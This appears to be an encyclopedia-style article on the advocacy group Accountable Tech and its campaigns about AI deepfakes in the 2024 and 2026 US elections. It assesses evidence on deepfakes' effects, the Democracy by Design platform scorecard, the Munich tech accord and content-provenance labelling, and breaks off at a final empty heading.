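# Accountable Tech on generative AI, deepfakes and the 2024 elections

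## Accountable Tech and the threat it saw in AI-generated fakes

Accountable Tech was an American campaign group that worked from 2020 to 2025 to hold social media companies accountable for the harm their products did to elections, privacy and children. In 2023 it turned part of its effort to generative AI, programs that produce text, pictures, sound or video. It expected people to use these programs to deceive voters in 2024, when more than 50 countries were due to vote. The group asked platforms to change how they handled political material, dismissed the industry's own promises as too weak, and backed binding rules on fakes in campaign advertising. It took all three positions because it believed the danger was large and close. A fair amount of evidence from 2024 and from the US midterms of November 2026 is now available to test that belief.

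Nicole Gill and Jesse Lehrich founded Accountable Tech in May 2020. Gill had led national campaigns on marriage equality, tax reform and health care, according to its *About Our Leadership*. Lehrich had been a foreign policy spokesman for Hillary Clinton's campaign. Axios' *Nonprofit targets Facebook employees in new ad campaign* (2020) described one of their first efforts, a series of Facebook ads that used Mark Zuckerberg's own words to urge Facebook employees to press the company over harmful content.

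Outsiders could learn little about who funded Accountable Tech. Axios' *Dark money fights dark money* (2021) reported that the group operated under the legal umbrella of the North Fund, a progressive nonprofit in Washington. The North Fund was its fiscal sponsor, which let it work like any other nonprofit without filing its own financial information with the tax authorities. The North Fund's budget grew from $9.3 million in 2019 to nearly $50 million in 2020, and its president declined to name any donors. One later grant is on the public record. In October 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $200,000, through another nonprofit, the New Venture Fund, for the Accountable Tech Education Fund to organise advocates around AI governance. The limited disclosure was in tension with the group's demands for openness from companies, though it has no bearing on whether the group was right about deepfakes.

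Before it turned to AI, Accountable Tech mainly targeted what it called surveillance advertising, which meant tracking people online and selling advertisers access to them based on the resulting profiles. According to the group's *About Our Impact*, it coined the term in spring 2021, when it formed a coalition of more than 50 organisations to seek a ban. That September it filed a 65-page petition asking the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection regulator, to prohibit the practice as an "unfair method of competition". In 2020 it had published an election roadmap for platforms, a forerunner of its Democracy by Design recommendations of September 2023.

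In August 2025 the group announced that it was winding down. In *A message from Accountable Tech*, Gill told supporters that the fight was not over and that the group would put its efforts into Design It For Us, a youth-led coalition it had helped to start in 2022. Her list of achievements included the group's work on surveillance advertising, an investigation of how Google kept data about people seeking abortions, and research on Instagram's accounts for teenagers, but nothing on elections or deepfakes.

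### The warning of July 2023

A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that convincingly shows something that did not happen. The obvious harm is that people believe it. Another is that once people know convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on tape can dismiss the tape as fake. The advantage gained this way is called the liar's dividend. In *The Rising Threat of Deepfakes*, a post for Accountable Tech's website, Juarez (2024) gave the example of Donald Trump's false claim that Kamala Harris had used AI to inflate the crowds at her rallies.

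The group made its fullest case in the summer of 2023, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public comment on national priorities for AI. In its comment, Accountable Tech (2023) acknowledged bias, lost privacy and the exploitation of artists, but argued that no threat was more immediate than the damage generative AI could do to public debate and elections.

Social media companies had promised for years to police themselves, and lawmakers had let them. Accountable Tech believed the result was an information crisis that had pushed democracy to the brink, and it saw the same pattern starting with AI. Google's president of global affairs had praised an incremental approach, and Microsoft's chief economist had argued against regulating AI before "some meaningful harm" had occurred. In its comment, the group rejected waiting for proof of harm before regulating.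 With an election sixteen months away, that could mean waiting until after the vote.

Accountable Tech argued in its comment that convincing fakes used to take skill and time, but anyone could now make them with tools already on the market. On the night before a vote in Chicago's mayoral race that spring, a Twitter account posing as a local news outlet posted a fake video of the candidate Paul Vallas voicing an unpopular opinion on police reform, and it circulated widely. Later, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared realistic AI-generated images of Trump, his rival for the Republican nomination, hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. The third example was unrelated to elections. A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices, which was the only measurable effect the comment named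 for any of the three fakes.

The group then proposed remedies that did not need Congress. It argued that existing laws already applied to AI and that agencies should enforce them at once. The comment cited the Civil Rights Act of 1957, the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act, which makes it a crime to conspire to stop people from voting freely. The group also asked for a ban on surveillance advertising, arguing that AI might soon use each voter's data profile to write a different political ad for them, and it supported a petition asking the Federal Election Commission to act on deceptive AI ads.

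The comment cited the then-recent conviction of Douglass Mackey, who had used social media to spread false voting instructions, as proof that old laws could reach online deception. But a federal appeals court threw out the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that Mackey joined a conspiracy. Old laws may well cover AI fakes, but each requires proof of particular elements, and a conspiracy law may not apply to someone who uses a voice-cloning program alone.

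Six months after the comment, an incident seemed to confirm it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated phone calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A New Orleans street magician made the imitation in 20 minutes for one dollar, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The calls became a standard example in the field. Accountable Tech's *Deepfakes, Robocalls and AI, Oh My!* (2024), a notice of an interview Gill gave to CNN, cited them as a sign that AI had already entered the race. The case also supports a calmer reading, since federal regulators imposed a $6 million fine on the political consultant who had hired the magician, and nobody repeated the stunt on a comparable scale before November.

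### What 140 million views can show

In October 2024, as part of Accountable Tech's campaign against political deepfakes, Juarez wrote that more than ten viral deepfakes about the US election had reached over 140 million viewers since January. They included AI-made videos of Harris discussing deeply personal matters and pictures of Trump wading through floodwater after a hurricane.

The number is large, and it measures exposure. Totals of this kind normally add up views, so one person can be counted many times. They also include people who scrolled past in a second, laughed, or saw the clip in a post exposing it as fake. Juarez acknowledged that some of the items carried labels. To learn whether a fake deceived anyone, a researcher would have to ask viewers what they believed afterwards and compare them with similar people who had not seen it. Even a fake that deceived someone may not have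 changed their vote. Someone who took the floodwater picture for a real photograph may already have been a Trump supporter. Juarez offered no evidence on belief or votes, and almost nobody else had any either.

The most detailed independent study of the threat is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They sorted all 78 cases that WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024 by whether the maker meant to deceive, and estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI.

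Half of the cases, 39, involved no deceptive intent. Some were parody, some were chatbots getting election facts wrong, and many were campaigns translating a speech or polishing their material. One California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his words and had a clone of his voice speak them. Four of the remaining 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception. None of the deceptive items would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Kapoor and Narayanan also cited the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", meaning crude edits and footage passed off as something else, turned up seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election.

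This weakens the middle step of Accountable Tech's argument. The group was right that AI made deception cheaper, cutting the price of a fake from a few hundred dollars to one dollar, but a few hundred dollars never stopped anyone from trying to mislead a state's voters. The hard part is getting people to see a fake and believe it, and Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people who believe political falsehoods mostly agree with their message already. The saving would matter more in the scenario the 2023 comment warned of, with thousands of different fakes tailored to thousands of voters, because paying a few hundred dollars for each would be ruinous. The essay describes no such case from 2024.

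Kapoor and Narayanan's analysis also has limits as evidence. It relied on a database of known cases, which leaves out any fakes that nobody noticed. A similar list kept by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it covered a longer period. Kapoor and Narayanan did not measure how the fakes affected the people who saw them.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reached a similar view by following successive elections. By May 2024 its security centre had found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, TechInformed reported. A later report from the centre, excerpted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, described the volume of viral AI disinformation in the US campaign as moderate but far higher than in earlier elections. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*,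 told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the centre had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on any result in 2024. He explained that there was little AI-made material compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed it often already shared its politics.

A finding of "no conclusive evidence" is weaker than a finding of no effect. Such monitoring would catch a fake that drastically changed an election's result but miss one that changed a few hundred votes. Stockwell thought the risk was higher in local races, where voters are more open to persuasion and there are fewer fact-checkers. The Vallas video, the group's earliest example, appeared in such a race, where the reassuring national studies are least informative.

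Other reviews reached similar conclusions, with different emphases. In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, written for the Munich Security Conference, Carr and Köhler (2024) judged AI disinformation campaigns rarer and less effective than most people had expected. In *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) answered "yes and no" to the question of whether the fears had been overblown. They wrote that the worst had not happened, but that campaigns had put out misleading deepfake ads and activists had used AI in efforts to suppress votes. Election results also would not show every harm. The researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes had worked, seemingly quite well, at stirring up partisan hostility and hardening false impressions of candidates.

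### Creation or distribution

In February 2024, Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal (2024) argued in *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections*, a New York University report, that the leading technological threat to that year's elections was the distribution of false, hateful and violent material on social media, regardless of how it was made. They reported that Elon Musk had fired about 80 per cent of X's staff, including most of its elections team, and that Meta had cut its elections team from more than 300 people to 60.

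Accountable Tech could accept most of this. It had spent three years attacking the business model behind that distribution, and its Democracy by Design proposals dealt largely with how posts spread, regardless of their content. The argument is a stronger objection to its demands about AI in particular, such as labels on every AI-generated political post, because a platform could meet those in full and still carry the crude edits that outnumbered deepfakes seven to one.

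### The 2026 midterms

Findings from 2024 might only reflect immature tools and cautious campaigns, but neither description held by 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had counted 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI up to 11 October. More than $137 million had been spent on them, compared with the less than $50,000 the group had found for 2024. Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81 per cent of the ads.

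The count includes ads that used AI for ordinary stock footage, such as a handshake, as well as clear deepfakes. An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed a fake version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech on God and gender that Talarico never gave.

More than 70 per cent of the videos carried no notice that AI was involved. In the spring, by contrast, 48 per cent of the first 33 ads had carried one, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. The true share without a notice may be higher. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the team found ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which favours labelled ads, and calls its figures an undercount.

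The group's forecast that campaigns would take up these tools came true two years late, but its forecast about the consequences was less accurate. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), an NPR report published after the vote, said the ads had failed to move the electorate. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won. That one result is limited evidence, because Republicans paid for most of the AI ads and lost up and down the ballot, and they could have gained a little from the ads without anyone being able to tell. Still, $137 million was enough spending that a large effect should have been visible.

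### Doubt as the harm

Accountable Tech could have answered that fakes can erode trust without changing votes, a possibility these findings do not fully address. Its 2023 comment had listed lost faith in institutions alongside manipulated elections, and Juarez made the liar's dividend part of her case. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are critics of the deepfake alarm, also called the liar's dividend a real danger, but left it outside the scope of their essay. In September 2026, Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worried voters would begin to doubt what was real. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters could be tempted to conclude, "I'm not going to believe anything".

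The evidence for this harm is weaker than the level of concern suggests, and consists mostly of single episodes and expert opinion. Trust in American media had also been falling for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as polarisation. Stockwell's team did find people in 2024 who were unsure whether the election material they saw was authentic. It also recorded a case from the British general election in which rumours spread that a candidate did not exist, because the profile photograph looked AI-edited. The candidate was real and received online abuse anyway. Stockwell partly blamed exaggerated talk about AI and elections, which he thought had created conditions where such theories could thrive. If he is right, a warning that deepfakes have reached 140 million viewers can add to the doubt it is meant to prevent.

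## Democracy by Design and the scorecard of ten platforms

Most of what Accountable Tech asked of social media companies before the 2024 elections did not depend on anyone spotting a deepfake. On 27 September 2023 the group and nine other organisations published Democracy by Design, a list of election recommendations for online platforms. The launch statement, Accountable Tech's *Leading Civil Society Groups Introduce Election Integrity Framework for Online Platforms* (2023), lists the partners as the Center for American Progress, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center for Humane Technology, Common Cause, EPIC, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Issue One, Public Knowledge and Ranking Digital Rights.

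The coalition called its list content-agnostic because the measures apply to posts regardless of what they say. For example, a platform can slow down every post that is spreading unusually fast without first deciding which are true. Accountable Tech's *Democracy By Design* (2023) explains the reasons for this approach. Partisan disputes over which posts platforms should allow were growing more bitter, and repressive governments were using the fight against disinformation as cover for censorship. The coalition hoped that changes to product design would avoid both problems and suit countries with very different laws.

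### Friction, strikes and feeds

The recommendations came under three headings: friction and context, safeguards against manipulation, and transparency. Friction means design features that slow or interrupt sharing. The mildest kind is a pop-up that asks people if they want to read an article before sharing it, or tells them the article is old. The coalition also wanted click-through warnings on material from state-run media and distinct badges for election authorities' accounts.

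A virality circuit breaker is a stronger measure, modelled on the automatic halts that financial markets use to stop panic selling. When a post began to spread unusually fast, the platform's software would flag it and briefly stop promoting it. Anyone who clicked on the post or tried to share it would see a screen explaining its status. The coalition let each company set its own thresholds, but wanted companies to explain their policies and publish figures on how they used them. It cited a Snap executive's testimony that the company checked every post on Spotlight, Snapchat's public video feed, before 25 people had seen it.

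The limit on resharing would apply during "election season", which the coalition defined as the period from 60 days before the vote until after the peaceful transfer of power. Once a post had been reshared from one person to the next several times, the share button would disappear. The Center for Humane Technology had campaigned for a cut-off after two such steps, and pointed out that people could still copy and paste the post. The limit would not stop anyone determined to spread it, but it would put off people who share on impulse.

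Strike systems would penalize accounts that repeatedly broke a platform's rules. Most platforms already had some version, but they kept the details vague, and the rules they did spell out mostly covered when to suspend the worst offenders. The coalition wanted platforms to publish a scale of smaller penalties that grew with each offence, such as limits on resharing, less promotion by the algorithm, or a warning screen over the account's posts.

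The coalition's safeguards against manipulation included giving users control over their feeds. As election season began, a platform would tell users how its recommendation system worked and let them change it so that it no longer relied on profiling them or maximising engagement. A user might choose a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, or one that prioritised authoritative news. The platform would respect that choice for at least the rest of the season.

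On transparency, the coalition asked each platform to put all its election policies in one place, report frequently during election season, and give independent researchers direct access to data. The reports would cover the most popular election posts, enforcement figures, and the number of staff working on elections, by department and language.

### The AI items

Four of the recommendations concerned AI. The coalition asked platforms to prohibit the use of generative AI or manipulated media to:

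- falsely depict election irregularities, such as the burning of ballots;
- fraudulently misrepresent what public figures have said or done, whether in images, audio or video;
- create personalised political or issue ads that microtarget voters, showing them different content generated from their personal data.

It also asked platforms to adopt strong provenance standards, which are shared technical formats that record the origin and editing history of a piece of media. It asked them to require clear disclosure in any political or issue ad containing AI-generated images, video or audio.

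The bans on fake irregularities and on fakes of public figures are hard to reconcile with the content-agnostic label. Before removing a video of burning ballots, a moderator has to find out whether any ballots were burned. For fakes of politicians, the coalition's test was whether the material was "likely to harmfully deceive voters", and it suggested a narrow exemption for clearly labelled satire. Moderators would therefore have to judge truth, likely harm and whether something is satire, which the coalition had hoped to avoid arguing about. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in the friction proposals, which included warning screens over "misleading or unverified election information".

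The bans may still be good policy. Because they cover manipulated media as well as AI, they would apply to some of the crude edits that outnumbered deepfakes in 2024, though not to genuine footage with a false caption. But the coalition could defend a circuit breaker by saying that the platform had taken no view on what anyone said, and it could not defend the bans that way.

### Testing the friction proposals

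Accountable Tech argued that the platforms' own research supported many of its ideas. Its main example was Facebook researchers' finding that users were four times more likely to see a falsehood in a reshare of a reshare than in the News Feed in general. Kantrowitz (2021) had covered the leaked research in *The Case To Reform The Share Button, According To Facebook's Own Research*. The effect of limiting such reshares would also depend on how common falsehoods are. If 1 per cent of posts in the News Feed were false, for example, 4 per cent of these reshares would be, and a limit would slow down 24 true posts for every false one. Facebook staff planned a month-long trial of limits on the speed and depth of resharing in countries at risk of violence, according to an internal document titled *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*.

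Better evidence came later from *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (2024), in which González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues traced how about a billion posts by American adults spread between July 2020 and February 2021. Posts that fact-checkers rated false travelled mostly from person to person in long, narrow chains, while other posts spread mainly through Pages with large followings. A limit on long chains should affect false posts more than true ones. The study also supports strike systems, provided they cover ordinary accounts. Individual users posted 89 per cent of the roughly 114,000 false posts that reached at least 100 reshares, yet Facebook aimed its penalties for repeat offenders mainly at Pages and Groups.

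The results for circuit breakers are less encouraging. False posts spread more slowly than others, so a breaker that responded only to speed would mostly interrupt ordinary popular posts. Facebook used a "virality circuit breaker" around the 2020 election, and the number of widely shared false posts fell by about 90 per cent between July and December. However, the company introduced many emergency measures at once, the decline began before those measures took effect, and Meta did not give the academic researchers the further details they asked for. The number of widely shared political posts in general also fell, by about 70 per cent. The breaker may have helped, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much, or how much legitimate discussion it suppressed.

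TikTok reported that prompting people to reconsider before sharing a video reduced shares by 24 per cent. The prompt appeared on videos that fact-checkers had assessed but could not verify, and it made "cancel" the easier choice. This is a large effect for a small design change, although the figure is TikTok's own and covers only sharing. The result is weak support for a content-agnostic approach, because fact-checkers had to assess each video first.

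The most direct test of resharing was an experiment during the 2020 election, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023). Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users for three months. These users saw far less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. By the end they also knew less about the news, but their political attitudes and polarisation had not changed significantly. In Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Guess explained that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so reshares leave people better informed on balance.

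Democracy by Design proposed a milder limit, removing the button only after several reshares. That would leave most sharing alone, so the loss of knowledge would probably be smaller. The experiment also changed the feeds of individuals while everyone around them went on resharing, so it could not show what would happen if false posts stopped circulating across the whole network. Even so, its results give little reason to expect that a limit in the last 60 days of a campaign would change many people's opinions. The case for such a limit is that fewer people would see falsehoods.

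### Chronological feeds

The same research team gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds from October to December 2020, in a study of 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. These users spent much less time on the platforms. Those on Facebook saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends, but users on both platforms saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their attitudes did not change significantly. The result is awkward for the coalition, whose first example of a choice users might make was the chronological feed. Content from untrustworthy sources probably increased because chronological feeds don't push down sources the company distrusts, as ranking systems do.

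Later research on Twitter, now X, is more favourable to the coalition. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified partisan posts and hostility towards the other side. It increased the anger expressed in the political tweets users saw by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect.

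Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), people who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on matters such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Nature Asia reported that the algorithm had also made people more likely to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed keeps showing people the accounts they already follow, so offering a different feed 60 days before an election may come too late to undo the effect of the old one.

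These findings may not apply to every platform. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) found that brief exposure to slanted recommendations on YouTube changed attitudes little. Experiments on individuals can also miss changes in the debate as a whole. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to capture such changes in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, using a simulation built from Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. When they switched everyone in the simulation to a chronological feed, users spread their attention over more accounts, the audiences of different camps overlapped more, and engagement fell modestly. Prompts to think about accuracy left the separation between audiences essentially unchanged. The simulation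 covers whom people retweet, which may have little bearing on what they believe.

### How the scorecard worked

In March 2024 Accountable Tech graded ten platforms against the list of recommendations. *Democracy by Design* (2024) divides the recommendations into 18 items: seven on friction and context, five on manipulation and six on transparency. A platform earned 4 points for a sufficient policy, 2 for a partial one and 0 for none. Accountable Tech dropped any item that did not apply to a platform, then divided the platform's points by the points still available. It graded the policies in force on 16 February 2024.

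TikTok came first with 42 of 68 points, or 61.76 per cent. It earned 16 of 28 points on friction, 14 of 24 on transparency and 12 of 16 on manipulation. The manipulation score was out of 16 because TikTok did not allow political ads, so the researchers dropped the item on disclosure in them. Nextdoor, a network for neighbourhoods, came last with 12 of 72.

| Platform | Friction and context | Manipulation | Transparency | Total | Score |
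|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 16/28 | 12/16 | 14/24 | 42/68 | 61.76% |
| Facebook | 16/28 | 10/20 | 12/24 | 38/72 | 52.78% |
| Snapchat | 14/24 | 10/20 | 4/24 | 28/68 | 41.18% |
| Instagram | 8/28 | 10/20 | 8/24 | 26/72 | 36.11% |
| YouTube | 8/28 | 12/20 | 4/24 | 24/72 | 33.33% |
| Threads | 4/28 | 10/16 | 2/24 | 16/68 | 23.53% |
| LinkedIn | 4/28 | 8/20 | 4/24 | 16/72 | 22.22% |
| X | 10/28 | 6/20 | 0/24 | 16/72 | 22.22% |
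| Discord | 4/28 | 4/16 | 4/24 | 12/68 | 17.65% |
| Nextdoor | 2/28 | 10/20 | 0/24 | 12/72 | 16.67% |

### Problems with the grades

The scores look more precise than they are. Threads and Discord carried no ads, yet both earned full marks for prohibiting AI-personalised political ads. The researchers had dropped the item on disclosure in political ads for both platforms because they had no ads. If they had also dropped the item on personalised ads, Threads would have fallen to 18.75 per cent and Discord to 12.5 per cent, which would have put Discord last instead of Nextdoor. LinkedIn and TikTok both banned political ads, but the researchers gave LinkedIn a zero for disclosure and dropped the item for TikTok.

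The tables and the written explanations sometimes disagree. Discord's grade for user control of feeds is "No" in the table but "N/A" in the text, because Discord does not recommend content by algorithm. Without that item, Discord scores 12 of 64 points, or 18.75 per cent, instead of 17.65. YouTube's grade for publishing enforcement data is "No" in the table but "Partial" in the text, which would raise its total to 36.11 per cent, level with Instagram. TikTok and Facebook still rank highest under any of these corrections, but the order near the bottom depends on them.

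Every item also carries the same weight. The two bans on deepfakes are worth 8 of the 72 possible points, while four items about the contents of transparency reports are worth 16. Snapchat got full marks for both bans but scored only 41.18 per cent overall, so the total is a poor guide to how well a platform had prepared for deepfakes.

Accountable Tech's first listed finding was also its most misleading. Its *All Major Social Media Platforms Are Failing on Election Preparedness Policies* (2024) reported that "just 20% of platforms", TikTok and Snapchat, had policies against deceptively manipulated media of public figures. In the table, those two have a "Yes", Discord has a "No", and the other seven have a "Partial". The 20% figure counts all seven as having no ban. But Facebook's policy covered AI-made videos that faked someone's words, though not their actions, and Nextdoor prohibited doctored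 images designed to make a candidate seem unfit for office. Accountable Tech was right to criticise the gaps, but most readers would have thought the 20% figure meant that eight platforms had no rule at all.

A larger limitation is that the researchers graded companies' written policies. Accountable Tech acknowledged that nobody could know how Meta enforced its many policies. So a company that published a good rule and ignored it would score higher than one that diligently removed fakes under a vague rule.

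### A second assessment

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, one of the nine partners, published its own review in September 2024. *US Election Platform Preparedness Comparative Analysis* (Frances-Wright, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) answers 39 questions about Meta, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, based on the companies' replies and their published rules. It gives no total scores, which avoids the problems of weighting.

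They disagreed with Accountable Tech about TikTok's ban on fakes of public figures, rating a similar item "Unclear" in their table and "Partial" in their text. TikTok allowed AI-made content showing public figures if the creator labelled it, except in certain contexts such as political endorsements. On that reading, only one of the ten platforms had a full ban. But TikTok had recently updated its rules, so the two groups may have graded different versions.

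The groups also differed on viral posts. Accountable Tech gave Snapchat its only "Yes" for a circuit breaker and gave Facebook and X a "No". Frances-Wright and colleagues asked whether each platform had a system for reviewing viral content, and answered "No" for Snapchat and "Yes" for Meta, X and TikTok. The answers differed partly because the questions did, since Meta's fact-checkers could review a viral post without any automatic pause. But both groups judged Snapchat on its promise that unvetted posts could not go viral. Accountable Tech accepted the promise, while the institute's researchers pointed out that Spotlight now took posts that nobody had curated.

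The institute's companion report, *US Election Platform Preparedness* (2024), blamed the lack of American rules that would let outsiders check whether platforms follow their own policies. It noted that TikTok had admitted to fact-checking only 15 pieces of content in six months in the EU countries where it had coverage. TikTok had the highest score on Accountable Tech's list.

### What has changed since

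Some of the grades were soon out of date. During 2024 Meta shifted from removing manipulated media to labelling it, after its Oversight Board criticised the old policy. The new approach covered more kinds of fakes but left more of them online. TikTok began publishing monthly reports on covert influence operations in May, and in September it opened an online hub with regular updates on the election misinformation it was acting against.

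The biggest reversal was Meta's announcement in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. In Accountable Tech's *Meta moves to end fact-checking program in shift before Trump term* (2025), Gill accused Mark Zuckerberg of "reopening the floodgates" to the hate and disinformation that had led to the attack on the Capitol. Facebook's "Yes" for warning screens over misleading election posts had depended on fact-checkers' ratings. Changing that grade to "No" would lower Facebook's score from 52.78 to 47.22 per cent, a small drop for the loss of a programme that reviewed viral falsehoods across the country. Meta was free to end the programme because no American law required it.

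## The Munich accord and the letter to five platforms

On 16 February 2024, 20 technology companies announced a voluntary pledge on election deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. Accountable Tech's scorecard graded policies as they stood on the same date. Bruegel's *Tech firms’ promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024) lists Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap, X and LinkedIn among the signatories, which run most of the large social networks in the West. It also lists AI developers such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Seven more companies joined later. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, did not sign.

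### What the companies signed

AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines deceptive AI election content as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that either deceptively fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. The definition leaves out text, so it would not cover a chatbot that wrote the wrong polling date. It also leaves out crude edits made without AI, although the companies acknowledged that people could use these for similar purposes.

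The companies committed to eight steps "through 2024":

1. develop technology to reduce the risks, and work toward attaching machine-readable marks to realistic AI content "as appropriate";
2. assess their AI models for the risk of misuse;
3. seek to detect deceptive AI election content on their platforms;
4. seek to "appropriately address" what they detect;
5. share good practice, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals;
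6. tell the public how they deal with such content;
7. keep talking to civil society groups, academics and other experts;
8. support public education about deceptive AI content.

The companies set no deadline for any of the accord's eight steps, no measure of success and no penalty for failure. The Associated Press report *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) opened with the promise of "reasonable precautions". That phrase comes from a list of general goals that precedes the steps. The companies speak there of "researching, investing in, and/or deploying" such precautions, so a company could keep the promise by doing only research. Just Security's *Tracking Tech Company Commitments to Combat the Misuse of AI in Elections* (2024) complained that "reasonable", "swift", "proportionate" and "appropriate" were all left undefined.

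The companies also did not promise to ban or remove deepfakes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told O'Brien and Swenson that each company had its own content policies and that the accord was not meant to "impose a straitjacket on everybody". X's signature was a surprise after Elon Musk's staff cuts, and the loose wording probably helped persuade the company to sign.

### Too late, or a useful start

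In a statement for Accountable Tech (2024) the same day, Gill accused the companies of rushing out AI with "little to no regard" for its power to spread disinformation, discrimination, hate and violence. "We needed labels on AI content yesterday," she said. She expected voters to struggle to tell truth from fiction that year unless a strong provenance standard and clear labels on all AI-generated content were in place immediately.

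She criticized the companies for negligence and delay. She wanted a faster and much broader version of something they had already promised to work toward. She did not call for legislation or discuss enforcement in the statement, though her group supported binding rules elsewhere.

Other groups made the argument about enforcement. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" and noted that about half of the signatories had made similar promises to the Biden administration the previous summer. It asked for monthly reports with figures on staff, spending and the AI content each company had removed. The media advocacy group Free Press was more concerned with the platforms' record. In an email to supporters, *More empty promises in the face of alarming AI threats* (2024), it counted 17 policies that Meta, X and YouTube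 had eliminated between them in 2023 and called for platforms to enforce stronger rules against lies.

The signatories made modest claims for the accord. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in GZERO Media's *Tech accord on AI & elections will help manage the ‘new reality’* that it would help to manage the problem but not completely solve it. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, accepted that the accord was vague and unenforceable, but called these criticisms "beside the point" because nobody had a complete solution and no government could have put one into force before the 2024 elections.

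Bruegel was probably right about the timetable for legislation, but the companies didn't need legislation to write a reporting date and a common set of figures into the accord that February. Without these, it was later very hard to tell which company had done what.

### From a file to a label

Gill's demand and the companies' promise both relied on provenance standards. The main one comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The records it specifies are called Content Credentials.

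When someone makes a video with an AI tool that follows the standard, the tool writes a short record of how it made the file. The record includes a hash, a string of characters computed from the video that would come out differently if anyone changed the video. The tool then signs the record with a secret key and stores it in the file. Anyone with the right software can recompute the hash, check the signature and read the record. An editing program can add a signed record of its own.

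When a user uploads the video, the platform's software finds the entry in the record stating that AI made the file and adds a visible label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms that described reading such embedded signals. On TikTok, creators cannot remove a label that the system has applied. Pinterest also runs classifiers, programs that guess from the image itself whether AI made it.

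The chain can break at several points. Some tools never add the record. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that a version of OpenAI's video generator Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark. Other tools use a different mark, such as Meta's image generator, which wrote its AI notice in an older metadata field. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reported that Instagram recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

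Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that cropping an AI-generated video could remove the metadata that records its origin, as could saving the video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere. Someone who wants to deceive voters can do either on purpose, or choose a tool that doesn't mark its output, so the system works best on people who have no reason to hide their use of AI.

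Provenance records have limits even when they survive. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) stress that provenance describes a file's history and does not show that its content is true. A genuine, correctly signed photograph can still carry a false caption. They also found that a forger could change the recorded time of signing without detection, and that approved checking tools sometimes disagreed about the same file. In one example, an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state, whose office oversees elections, passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had altered it. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

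### How often platforms apply labels

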